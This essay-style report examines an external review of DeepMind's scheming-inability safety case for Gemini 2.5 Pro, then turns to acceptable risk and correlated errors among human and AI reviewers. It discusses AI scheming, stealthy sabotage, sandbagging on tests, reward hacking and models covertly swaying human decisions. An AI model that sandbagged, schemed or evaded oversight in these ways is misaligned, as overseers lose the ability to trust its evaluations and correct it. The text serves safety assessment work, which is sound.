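A reviewer first needs to know which decision the case is supposed to support, and here the reviewers couldn't tell. DeepMind cites the case in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card (the short public document that describes a model), which suggests it played some part in the release. But in its later Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers listed fourteen purposes that DeepMind might have had, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. They then judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant the case as research, it would not need to fill many of the gaps the reviewers found.

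The next problem was the top-level claim. DeepMind's diagram says that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly discusses harm through scheming, and the abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind deliberately chose the broad wording because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That wording also covers harm from mistakes, and the case contains no separate argument about those.

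DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either. In another paper, it described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on a threshold, the developer has to state which one it is using. To continue, they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They based it on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale for assessing risks.

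"Internal deployment" was just as unclear. It could mean use by Google DeepMind staff or by anyone at Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. The model could do far more damage if everyone at Google had access to it.

The reviewers also needed a description of the system, so they wrote one. It lists eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that assembles prompts, the model's memory, its tools, the monitors and the logs. By their account, DeepMind's evaluations tested only one of the eleven, the language model. But the other components can make up for what the model lacks. For example, a model that cannot work out where it is running may get that information from the prompt or from notes the system keeps from earlier sessions.

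A safety case also needs an expiry date. DeepMind limited this one to the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie the limit to anything measurable. The reviewers pointed out that situational awareness and planning make a model more useful, so DeepMind would spend those months trying to improve the abilities it had argued the model lacked. Their review is dated April 2026, almost a year after DeepMind's paper, so it came too late to affect any decision made within the four months.

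### How else could the model cause harm?

DeepMind had described three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers considered this a useful start but found no structured list of hazards and no argument that these three were the only ones. They held group brainstorming sessions and worked out four routes to severe harm in detail.

| Route to severe harm | Would the model need stealth and situational awareness? | How plausible did the reviewers find it? |
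|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems, and a more capable successor takes advantage. | Situational awareness probably, stealth generally not | Low to moderate, but rising |
| Staff rely on AI so heavily that they stop understanding their own systems. | Neither | High, unless oversight is robust |
| A misaligned model causes the harm directly. | Some of both, but less than DeepMind assumed | From low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
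| An employee gives the model too much access by mistake. | Neither, though both would help | Moderate, without further safeguards |

The reviewers based these ratings on their own judgement, without data on how often such things happen. But even an unlikely route counts against the claim that severe harm requires both abilities.

If the top-level claim were about scheming, DeepMind could fairly reply that the case need not cover careless employees. The reviewers recommend narrowing the claim to scheming, though they would also accept additional arguments for the other routes. Narrowing the claim would deal with the second and fourth rows of the table, but not the first and third, where a misaligned model does the damage.

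The reviewers used these routes to decide how strict to be. Following a method from the car industry, they asked how bad the harm could be, how much would be exposed to it, and whether anyone could control it once it began. The harm was severe by definition. Exposure was substantial even if only DeepMind staff used the model. Control was doubtful because a scheming model tries to avoid being noticed. In aviation or car-making, this combination would require a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment. The reviewers found that DeepMind's case fell well short of this, as does the rest of the field.

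### Doubts about the argument

Two reviewers then took one branch of the argument each, wrote down every defeater they could find, and criticised each other's work. Their published list has twenty defeaters, and DeepMind had already raised ten of them in its own paper. Here are two that DeepMind had noted and two that it had not:

- DeepMind had noted that AI agents may act faster than people can watch them, and so may need less stealth than a human would.
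- DeepMind had noted that it compared the model with very few people, and that their scores were noisy.
- The reviewers added that a model with no situational awareness could still cause severe harm if its prompt supplied the missing facts.
- The reviewers added that DeepMind had set the pass mark for the situational-awareness tests arbitrarily, and that it may be too low.

The reviewers present the list as a check of logical validity, but most of the defeaters concern whether a premise is true, not whether the argument's form is valid. Their main objection to the form is that DeepMind needs to show only that the model lacks stealth *or* lacks situational awareness. The guidance for Claims-Arguments-Evidence discourages arguments like this because a reader often needs both parts to be confident enough. The reviewers want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both, which would be an improvement.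 If either ability is enough for severe harm, as two of their defeaters suggest, a model that lacks only one could still cause that harm. Showing that both are missing would rule out harm that depends on either.

The safety case therefore depends heavily on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. DeepMind cited two sources for the claim that it requires situational awareness, and described its evidence as expert consensus. One of them, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses alignment failures that don't involve situational awareness, such as reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. Other papers that DeepMind cites mostly show how to measure situational awareness. The reviewers concluded that the literature supports the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

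DeepMind supported the stealth half by analogy with its staff. It argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do such harm. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph stating the analogy.

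They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a faulty code release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to an important system caused harm without hiding anything, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

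The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks, because the loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike example passes that threshold, and one good example is enough to refute a premise that contains the word "cannot". Both were accidents, so they don't show how often ordinary oversight would stop a deliberate saboteur. DeepMind could try to repair the premise by describing Google's controls and showing that they would catch such a bad update, but it would then be relying on those specific controls instead of on oversight in general.

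### How strongly do the tests support the claims?

Even if severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind still has to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one of them. DeepMind's evidence is that the model did badly on two sets of tests. To weigh such evidence, the reviewers used confirmation theory, which compares probabilities as in the earlier example of Model M's break-ins. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) allows the assessor to make this comparison informally.

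An invented example shows why the reviewers published no numbers. Suppose a model without situational awareness would fail a given test 80% of the time, and a model with it would fail 40% of the time. One failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2, so it doubles the odds that the model lacks situational awareness. DeepMind had eleven tests of situational awareness. If they were independent and the model failed all of them, the combined ratio would be 2¹¹ = 2,048, and a reader who started with even odds would become more than 99.9% confident that the model lacks the ability.

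But the reviewers found that nine of the eleven tests check essentially the same thing, whether the model notices that it must change a setting before it can finish its task. The other two check one further ability each. If the nine simply repeat one another, there are in effect only three tests, so the ratio is 2³ = 8 and the reader ends up about 89% confident. This one judgement about overlap changes the ratio by a factor of 256. The nine probably overlap only partly, and nobody has measured the 80% or the 40% either.

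The reviewers avoided numbers for much the same reasons. They thought the probabilities would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They also thought the real disagreement was about whether the tests measure the right abilities and whether the results carry over to deployment. So they used five verbal grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

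| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would require. | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on those tasks. | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth. | Weak confirmation |
| A model that fails the situational-awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness. | Weak confirmation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails those tasks. | Moderate confirmation |
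| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness. | Weak confirmation |

The grades are higher for what the model did in the tests than for what it could do in use. A model could fail a test of situational awareness because it stops too early or uses its tools badly. It might also do better with memory that lasts between sessions, which most of the tests did not allow.

Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim. A third was relevant but hard to interpret, because a model could fail it through poor planning. The reviewers seem to have been undecided about the remaining two. In one appendix they treat these tests as little evidence about stealth either way, and in another they count them as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

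The two reviewers who did this part of the work valued it because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but found the resulting grades of little direct use. Practitioners in the interview study had similar trouble with numbers. One asked whom to trust when two assessors entered totally different numbers. Others feared that managers and regulators would trust a baseless estimate just because it was expressed as a number.

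Two papers try to get around the problem, one using words and the other probabilities. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) let assessors describe their confidence in ordinary, vague terms, represent each term as a fuzzy set (a range of values with soft edges), and combine the sets by rules that anyone can inspect. So far they have demonstrated it on one automotive example. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby keep probabilities but calculate them differently depending on how independent the sub-claims are. That addresses the kind of overlap that the reviewers found among DeepMind's tests, although somebody still has to judge how large the overlap is. Verbal grades hide that judgement, so two reviewers can both write "moderate" with quite different strengths of evidence in mind.

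### Three counter-cases

In the last step, the reviewers assembled the doubts into counter-cases. A defeater is an objection to one point in a safety case, while a counter-case is a whole argument, with its own claims and evidence, that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The reviewers did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

The reviewers' first counter-case is that DeepMind's test results cannot establish that the abilities are missing. It has six parts, and the reviewers think any one of them would be enough if it were strong. They had objected to DeepMind's either-or argument, but the two situations differ because the burden of proof is on the developer.

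One of the six concerns is about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. DeepMind had named sandbagging as a limitation but gave no argument for ruling it out. As with Model M's failed break-ins, the scores alone can't show whether the model held back. The reviewers suggest checking this with techniques for drawing out hidden abilities, or with interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside the model.

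In another of the six, the reviewers go much further and argue that no amount of black-box testing (watching what a system does without examining how it works) can give enough assurance when severe harm is possible. Bloomfield and Rushby explain the reasoning with commercial aircraft, which must fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, the best prediction is that it has about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without failing. To show a failure rate of one in a billion per hour this way, engineers would have to test for about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years.

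Airlines can fly new aircraft because engineers have evidence about them besides test results. If the way a system was designed and built makes engineers 95% confident that it has no critical faults, then after *n* hours without a failure they can expect about 10*n* more. They also need assurance at first for only the first few months and the first few planes, and can add to it from experience. With both advantages, about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough. A language model doesn't come with the same advantages. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be impossible to find reasons for such prior confidence in a machine-learning system after it is built, because it lacks the structure and design that could supply them.

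If that is right, DeepMind's case would have failed however badly Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored, and so would every other inability case that rests on behavioural tests alone. The objection depends on how low the risk has to be, and nobody has shown that the aviation figure is right for an AI model used inside a company. But the limits proposed for AI are not obviously easier to meet. The aviation figure of one in a billion per hour adds up to about nine in a million over a year of continuous running, and Buhl and colleagues used a far stricter limit in their sketch, one in ten million per year.

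The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind assumes that people will watch AI systems at least as closely and effectively as they watch employees, but doesn't describe who would do the watching or how quickly they could step in. The reviewers list reasons to expect weaker oversight. AI can produce more output than people can realistically check, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. Companies save money by checking less. Busy people also tend to accept what a machine suggests. In one of DeepMind's own tests, current models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being caught, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that oversight works.

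The third counter-case is that tests of a product are never enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. Feakins and colleagues had made a similar complaint about alignment safety cases in general. The reviewers ask, for example, whether anyone controls changes to the model after testing, whether anyone independent has checked the testing software, and who has the authority to stop a deployment. These are good questions for a board to ask, but they are weaker as criticism of DeepMind, because Google may have all of these arrangements and not have described them in a paper about evaluations.

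### What would a reply have to settle?

DeepMind described its ten defeaters as important but expected the safety case to hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, but they found no estimate of the size of those risks and no explanation of why anyone should accept them. On the published evidence, therefore, the defeaters were unresolved and did not qualify as residual doubts. For the same reason, the reviewers did not assess overall confidence in the top-level claim.

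The reviewers completed only one round of what they think should be an exchange. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, assessors normally check the developer's work without redoing it, but here the reviewers had to supply a definition of severe harm, a model of the system and an analysis of the risks before they could check very much. The reviewers write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early for its unclear scope and asked for the missing documents.

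Some of the reviewers' objections would be easy to answer. DeepMind could explain in a paragraph what it means by "severe harm" and "internal deployment", and whether the safety case influenced the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Internal records might show whether Google's oversight is better than the reviewers feared. Finding out whether the model is more capable with its tools and memory attached would require new tests, which could raise or lower the weak grades. The sandbagging objection is harder to answer, because more failures on similar tests would not resolve it.

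A second round would also take time. The first took four person-months, and the reviewers accept that companies under commercial pressure will want something quicker. They don't know whether that is possible, or how many rounds a case like this would need. They suggest involving reviewers earlier, while the developer is still building the system. They also suggest that the company, rather than named employees, sign the safety case as its author. The company is responsible for the release, and its staff may find it easier to hear that an argument is wrong if their names are not on it.

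## Does acceptance by developers, regulators and auditors make a risk acceptable?

Suppose a chemicals firm wants Model M to run the valves and tanks at a plant beside a town of 20,000 people. The safety case puts the chance of a toxic release at one in 500 per year, and a release would kill about fifty residents. Each resident's yearly risk of dying this way is therefore about five in a million. The firm expects to save $30 million a year, which will go to shareholders and to customers who live elsewhere. Model M's developer, the regulator and an outside auditor all approve the safety case, but nobody has asked the residents whether they accept the risk.

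The three bodies could be wrong about the facts. The real chance of a release might be one in fifty, for example. But even if their estimate is right, the town may still have a good complaint, because whether a risk is worth bearing is a separate question from how large it is.

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, use a lift to illustrate the difference between descriptive and normative claims. An engineer who reports that the steel cables are a hundred times stronger than any load requires is making a descriptive claim, which measurement can confirm or refute. Someone else might accept the measurement but reply that a lift isn't safe enough until its cables are a thousand times stronger. That is a normative claim, because it calls for a stricter standard. They treat the statement that a system is "safe enough" as descriptive, because it means that the system meets a threshold.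 People make the value judgement earlier, when they set the threshold.

The chance that Model M opens the wrong valve doesn't depend on how many organisations have signed the safety case, though their agreement may be evidence about the size of the risk. Agreement can also change what someone is entitled to do. A patient's consent makes it permissible for a surgeon to operate, even though it doesn't make the operation less dangerous. Acceptance can therefore help to make a risk acceptable if it comes from the people exposed to it, but those who would breathe the gas at the plant are not the ones who accepted the risk.

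In practice the two questions overlap. Kaas and Habli concede that two people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it satisfies a requirement, partly because their values differ. Whether the plant meets a limit can even depend on the unit in which the limit is stated, although "five in a million per resident" and "a one-in-500 chance of fifty deaths" describe the same risk.

### Approval by a legitimate authority

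On one view, a risk is acceptable when a legitimate authority has approved it. The best argument for this is that people will keep disagreeing about how much risk to accept, so somebody has to decide, and a body that answers to the public has a better claim to decide than a company that stands to profit. Aviation works this way in the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

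If this view is right, only the regulator's approval, of the three at the plant, could make the risk acceptable. The developer and the auditor have no authority over the town, however competent they are. The regulator may have that authority if lawmakers whom the town helped to elect gave it the power to decide who should bear which risks. If they only gave it the power to check that the firm has met its legal duties, its approval doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable.

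Regulators can mistakenly approve an unacceptable risk. If approval were enough to make a risk acceptable, this would be impossible, and a resident who said a regulator had done so would be contradicting herself. The authority view is more convincing about who may allow the plant to run than about whether it ought to run.

### A justified threshold

Another view is that a risk is acceptable when it falls below a justified threshold, regardless of who has approved it. Officials change, and companies can pressure them. A limit set in advance applies equally to similar risks, and outsiders can check whether a decision complied with it. Kaas and Habli's account of "safe enough" fits this view well, although they add that people can always reconsider whether the threshold is right.

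The British "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test uses two limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until any further measure would cost grossly more than it was worth.

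Suppose the regulator applies these figures to each resident. The plant's risk of five in a million falls between the limits. A second shut-off system would cut the chance of a release by four-fifths and cost $800,000 a year. It would prevent an average of 0.08 deaths a year, so the firm would pay $10 million for each death prevented. Unless that cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, the plant fails the test until the firm installs the system, even though all three bodies have signed.

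ALARP therefore requires more than sign-off, but applying it still requires value judgements. Someone has to choose the limits, say what "grossly" means and decide what to measure. If the regulator had applied the upper limit to the chance of any fatal release, the plant's risk would have been twenty times too high.

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues questioned the idea of a fixed acceptable level of risk. They argued that people accept options, which carry risks along with other consequences, rather than risks as such. The town might accept a risk of five in a million if the only alternative were to close a plant where many residents work, but refuse the same risk on learning that $800,000 a year would remove most of it.

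### Fair treatment of the people at risk

If the firm installs the shut-off system, each resident's risk falls to one in a million, but the savings still go elsewhere. On a third view, a risk is acceptable only if the people who bear it have consented to it or are treated fairly.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes fairness part of the safety case. It places the technical arguments under an ethics argument based on four principles from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. The ethics argument's central claim is that benefits, tolerable remaining risks and tolerable limits on autonomy are shared equitably among everyone affected. To support this claim, the developer has to show, among other things, that no group has an unacceptable combination of roles, such as bearing risk without benefiting, and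 that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities.

The best argument for this view is that total harm can fall while some people are harmed more. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an added risk may be acceptable if the operator has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Suppose Model M also runs a plant in a distant city, where it prevents more deaths than it causes in the town. The principle could justify this arrangement because total deaths fall, even though the town is worse off.

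As described, the plant fails the York test because the town gets nothing in return for the risk. The firm could change that by paying residents or cutting their bills. Consent is harder to arrange, because if every resident had a veto, one person could block any factory or road, and the people at risk from a widely available AI model might include nearly everyone. Habli and colleagues don't ask for unanimity. They want trade-offs to be justified, and they want affected people "or their representatives" to understand and accept them. They give regulators as an example of such representatives.

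The regulator's signature could then count as acceptance on the town's behalf. But a regulator that only checked legal duties never considered what the town would get in return for the risk, so it can hardly have accepted that exchange for the residents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements. They illustrate one such method with a robot that helps people dress at home, whose designers can at least identify the user and ask about privacy and dignity.

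The fairness view best explains what is wrong at the plant. It still depends on the other two views, because someone has to say which remaining risks are "tolerable", and when residents disagree, some authority has to decide.

### Who decides which harms are severe?

Under the definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), harms that happen regularly don't count as severe, and the permanent destruction of humanity clearly does. Google DeepMind says that whether a harm in between is severe is "the purview of society", guided by how much risk society will tolerate and how it understands harm. The paper leaves governance questions that need wider public engagement outside its scope.

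*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* replies that the developer must still state the threshold it is using. A developer can do that without claiming the right to decide how much harm is tolerable. If it writes "this case covers events that kill at least 100 people", it gives regulators and the public a definite claim to accept or reject, without deciding for them that ninety deaths are tolerable. If a developer releases a model before society has reached a view, it has in effect chosen a limit, whether or not it wrote one down.

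The reviewers also objected that DeepMind hadn't explained why its case gives no assurance about less severe harms. The reviewers define severe harm as at least 100 deaths, thousands of casualties, or losses above $1 billion. The release at the plant would kill fifty people, so it might not count as severe, and a safety case limited to severe harm could leave it out.

### What do experts agree on?

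If society should decide, one might start by asking people who have thought about the problem. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. In autumn 2024, 166 of these 379 experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question. A separate public consultation on the OECD's AI website drew 45 participants.

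The experts had clear views about who should set thresholds:

| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Both governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

They agreed strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They also wanted something like the ALARP test, with an upper limit above which risks are unacceptable (1.25), a lower limit below which risks are broadly acceptable (0.91), and a duty to add safeguards between the two unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90).

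The experts agreed much less about where the limits should come from. They thought risk thresholds should be justified (1.42), but gave only moderate and nearly equal support to basing them on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). On average, they were neutral about basing them on the risks that people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02), and about whether crossing a threshold should automatically rule out deployment. None of the 98 statements included a figure for an acceptable risk.

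Averages also hide differences between sectors. Participants from outside the private sector tended to agree that companies should derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds (0.70), while private-sector participants were neutral (−0.08).

The survey gives some reason to think that AI companies shouldn't set thresholds alone. Experts rejected that option more firmly than any other, and they are well placed to know about conflicts of interest and how unreliable the risk estimates are. But the survey gives no reason to think that a particular risk is acceptable. An AI researcher may know better than the residents how likely Model M is to open the wrong valve, but has no comparable expertise in whether residents should have to live with that risk.

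The experts wanted input most from academic and research institutions (1.43), less from the people most affected (1.04) and least from the general public (0.66). Academics were also the largest group in the sample, at about a quarter. Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That concern is a good reason to let specialists estimate the risk, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether other people should bear it. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative, and note that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

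### Does complying with a framework make the risk acceptable?

Boards and regulators often hear a different argument, which says nothing about the people at risk:

1. The company's framework permits deployment if a model stays below certain capability thresholds or has the safeguards that those thresholds require.
2. Model M meets this condition.
3. Therefore the risk from Model M is acceptable.

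The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that any model which meets the condition poses an acceptable risk. An auditor who compares the test results with the framework checks only line 2. Lee and colleagues propose a more thorough check by a government body or accredited third party. It would examine whether the case is complete and consistent, whether its evidence is authentic, and whether it aligns with standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That would be useful, but somebody would still have to argue that a system which meets the standard is safe enough for the people exposed to it.

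The missing premise has some support if a public body wrote the framework after hearing from those people, but in frontier AI the developer has usually written the framework. Ziosi and colleagues explain that under general risk-management standards, an organisation judges risks against criteria it set for itself in advance. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds as proxies for risk, and these don't include the likelihood or severity of harm.

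Treating acceptance as proof that a risk is acceptable can make the argument circular. Suppose a board member asks why the risk from Model M is acceptable, and the company answers that it falls below the company's threshold. She asks why the threshold is right, and the company answers that it marks the level of risk the company accepts. The argument is still circular if a regulator and an auditor approve the model but take the threshold as given, because all three approvals rest on one value judgement, made by the party that profits from the model. The developer needs a reason for the threshold that doesn't depend on its own willingness to accept the risk, such as a limit on deaths that a public body has set.

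Some of the criteria a company can choose from do little to protect outsiders. One established technique, risk-bearing capacity, measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. The chemicals firm might easily survive paying compensation for fifty deaths. Many AI developers also rely on marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and that of a baseline, such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each of five successive models is 20% riskier than the one before, each increase may look modest, but the fifth model is about two and a half times as risky as the one the company started from.

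Frameworks are still useful because a company that publishes its limits before it tests a model can't quietly relax them when the results are bad. If a company breaks its own rules, that is a reason to worry, so compliance is worth checking even though it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to leave a safety margin in case a model improves after the assessment, the tests miss some of its abilities, or people get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave no margin.

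If Kaas and Habli are right that people make the value judgement when they set the threshold, that is also the time to consult those at risk. By the time the three bodies review the plant's safety case, residents can only object to a decision already made. Before setting the limit, the regulator could have told the town about the second shut-off system and asked what residents would want in return for the remaining risk.

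Frontier AI developers would find this harder because they often don't know who will bear the consequences when other companies build a model into their products. Ziosi and colleagues report that many frameworks call for developers to involve affected people, but that the methods for doing so remain limited or underused. The panels that the experts favoured are one possibility, though Schuett and colleagues say someone may first have to develop a structured process for creating them.

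## How strong is agreement as evidence that a safety case is right?

The three approvals may be good evidence that the estimate of the plant's risk is correct, though they can't make that risk worth bearing. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the three bodies were to agree if the safety case is right than if it is wrong. If they would have approved it either way, their agreement gives the town no evidence that it is right.

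Boaz Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) discusses a similar test from Alvin Goldman, under which a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If a thousand people blindly follow a guru, their shared opinion is no stronger evidence than the guru's alone.

### Three reviewers and one test

Suppose three reviewers examine the safety case for Model M. Each of them accepts a good case with probability 0.9 and a bad case with probability 0.3, and at the start a good case and a bad one are equally likely. If the reviewers make their errors independently, the likelihood ratio for unanimous acceptance is:

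0.9³ / 0.3³ = 0.729 / 0.027 = 27

Agreement among the three people raises the probability that the case is good from 0.50 to 0.96 (odds of 27 to 1), which is a large increase given that each of them accepts almost a third of bad cases.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 relies on the same independence. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question, each member is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent. Then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90% of the time. If each member is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows. Miller notes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, a survey of the field, that it is unclear when these conditions hold in practice,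 or how anyone would tell.

Independence would fail for Model M if all three reviewers relied on the forty practice break-ins and the model had recognised the practice networks. That would be a common-cause error, one fault that misleads several reviewers at once. Suppose a shared flawed test misleads everyone in 20% of bad cases, and in the other 80% each reviewer wrongly accepts with probability 0.125. Each reviewer still accepts 30% of bad cases:

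0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3

But unanimous acceptance is now much weaker evidence:

0.729 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³) ≈ 3.6

The probability that the case is good is now only 0.78. Checking each reviewer's track record would not reveal the problem, because their individual error rates haven't changed.

Adding reviewers would not help much either. At least 20% of bad cases get past all of them, however many there are, so the ratio can never exceed 1/0.2 = 5. The table shows what happens as the panel grows.

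| Verdict | Ratio if errors are independent | Ratio with the shared flawed test |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer accepts | 3 | 3 |
| Two reviewers both accept | 9 | 3.8 |
| Three reviewers all accept | 27 | 3.6 |
| Four reviewers all accept | 81 | 3.3 |
| Two of three accept, one rejects | 1.3 | 7.4 |

With the shared test, the third acceptance slightly lowers the ratio. If two reviewers have accepted a bad case, the flawed test is almost certainly the reason, so the third will almost certainly accept it too. The third would still reject a good case one time in ten.

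The last row is even odder, because a split vote is better evidence there than a unanimous one. The dissent shows that the test did not mislead everyone, which rules out the most likely way for a bad case to win two votes. This assumes that the flaw would fool every reviewer. Real flaws seldom do, so nobody should seek split votes. But a board that sees only approvals should ask whether a single flaw could have produced them all.

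The 20% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for AI safety cases. If the shared flaw affected only 1% of bad cases, the ceiling would be 100 instead of 5, and three acceptances would give a ratio of about 21. The strength of agreement as evidence therefore depends heavily on how often people who work separately make the same mistakes.

### Do people who work separately make separate mistakes?

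In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and using the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

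Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They gave all the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

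Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all were right more than 99% of the time. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Even if every program had failed 1% of the time, the chance of this happening at least once in a million tests would have been less than one in 4,000 if failures were independent. On his blog, Jack Ganssle quotes the experimenters' conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" for this problem.

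The students could make the same mistakes without copying from one another. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and when they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would probably not reduce these shared failures much.

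The experiment used only one problem, and the programmers were students, most of whom had only a few months' work experience. Supporters of the technique criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Still, the experiment is good evidence that keeping people apart doesn't make their errors independent. Reviewers of a safety case may well have more in common than the students did, because they usually read the same argument and the same test results.

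Knight and Leveson also noticed that researchers in some earlier experiments had counted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it, so they could not have seen an error that both versions made. A regulator who treats the auditor's agreement as proof that the auditor is right would miss shared errors in the same way.

### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

Companies now often use language models, sometimes in panels, to judge the work of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

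On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Some of this may be because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, but that wouldn't make the models' agreement any better as evidence. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

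Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one statement follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With *k* judges and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the number of independent judges the panel is worth is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would provide no more evidence than about 2.6 (1/0.39) independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them (odds of ten to one). Independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed (odds of about ten thousand to one). The panel as a whole was right 72.0%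 of the time, and its best member 71.8%.

Later studies found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.21 among ten AI judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The study did not establish whether this came from shared training, unwritten conventions, or disagreement among the human raters. Disagreement among raters complicates all studies of this kind, because the right answer may be doubtful where people disagree.

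If the correlation among the three reviewers of Model M were 0.21 or 0.39, and a common-cause error produced it, the ratio for unanimous acceptance would be about 8 or 5, respectively. Both are above 3.6 but far below 27. The comparison is rough because the correlations come from AI models answering short questions, and nobody has measured the correlation among human experts who review safety cases.

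### Delphi panels

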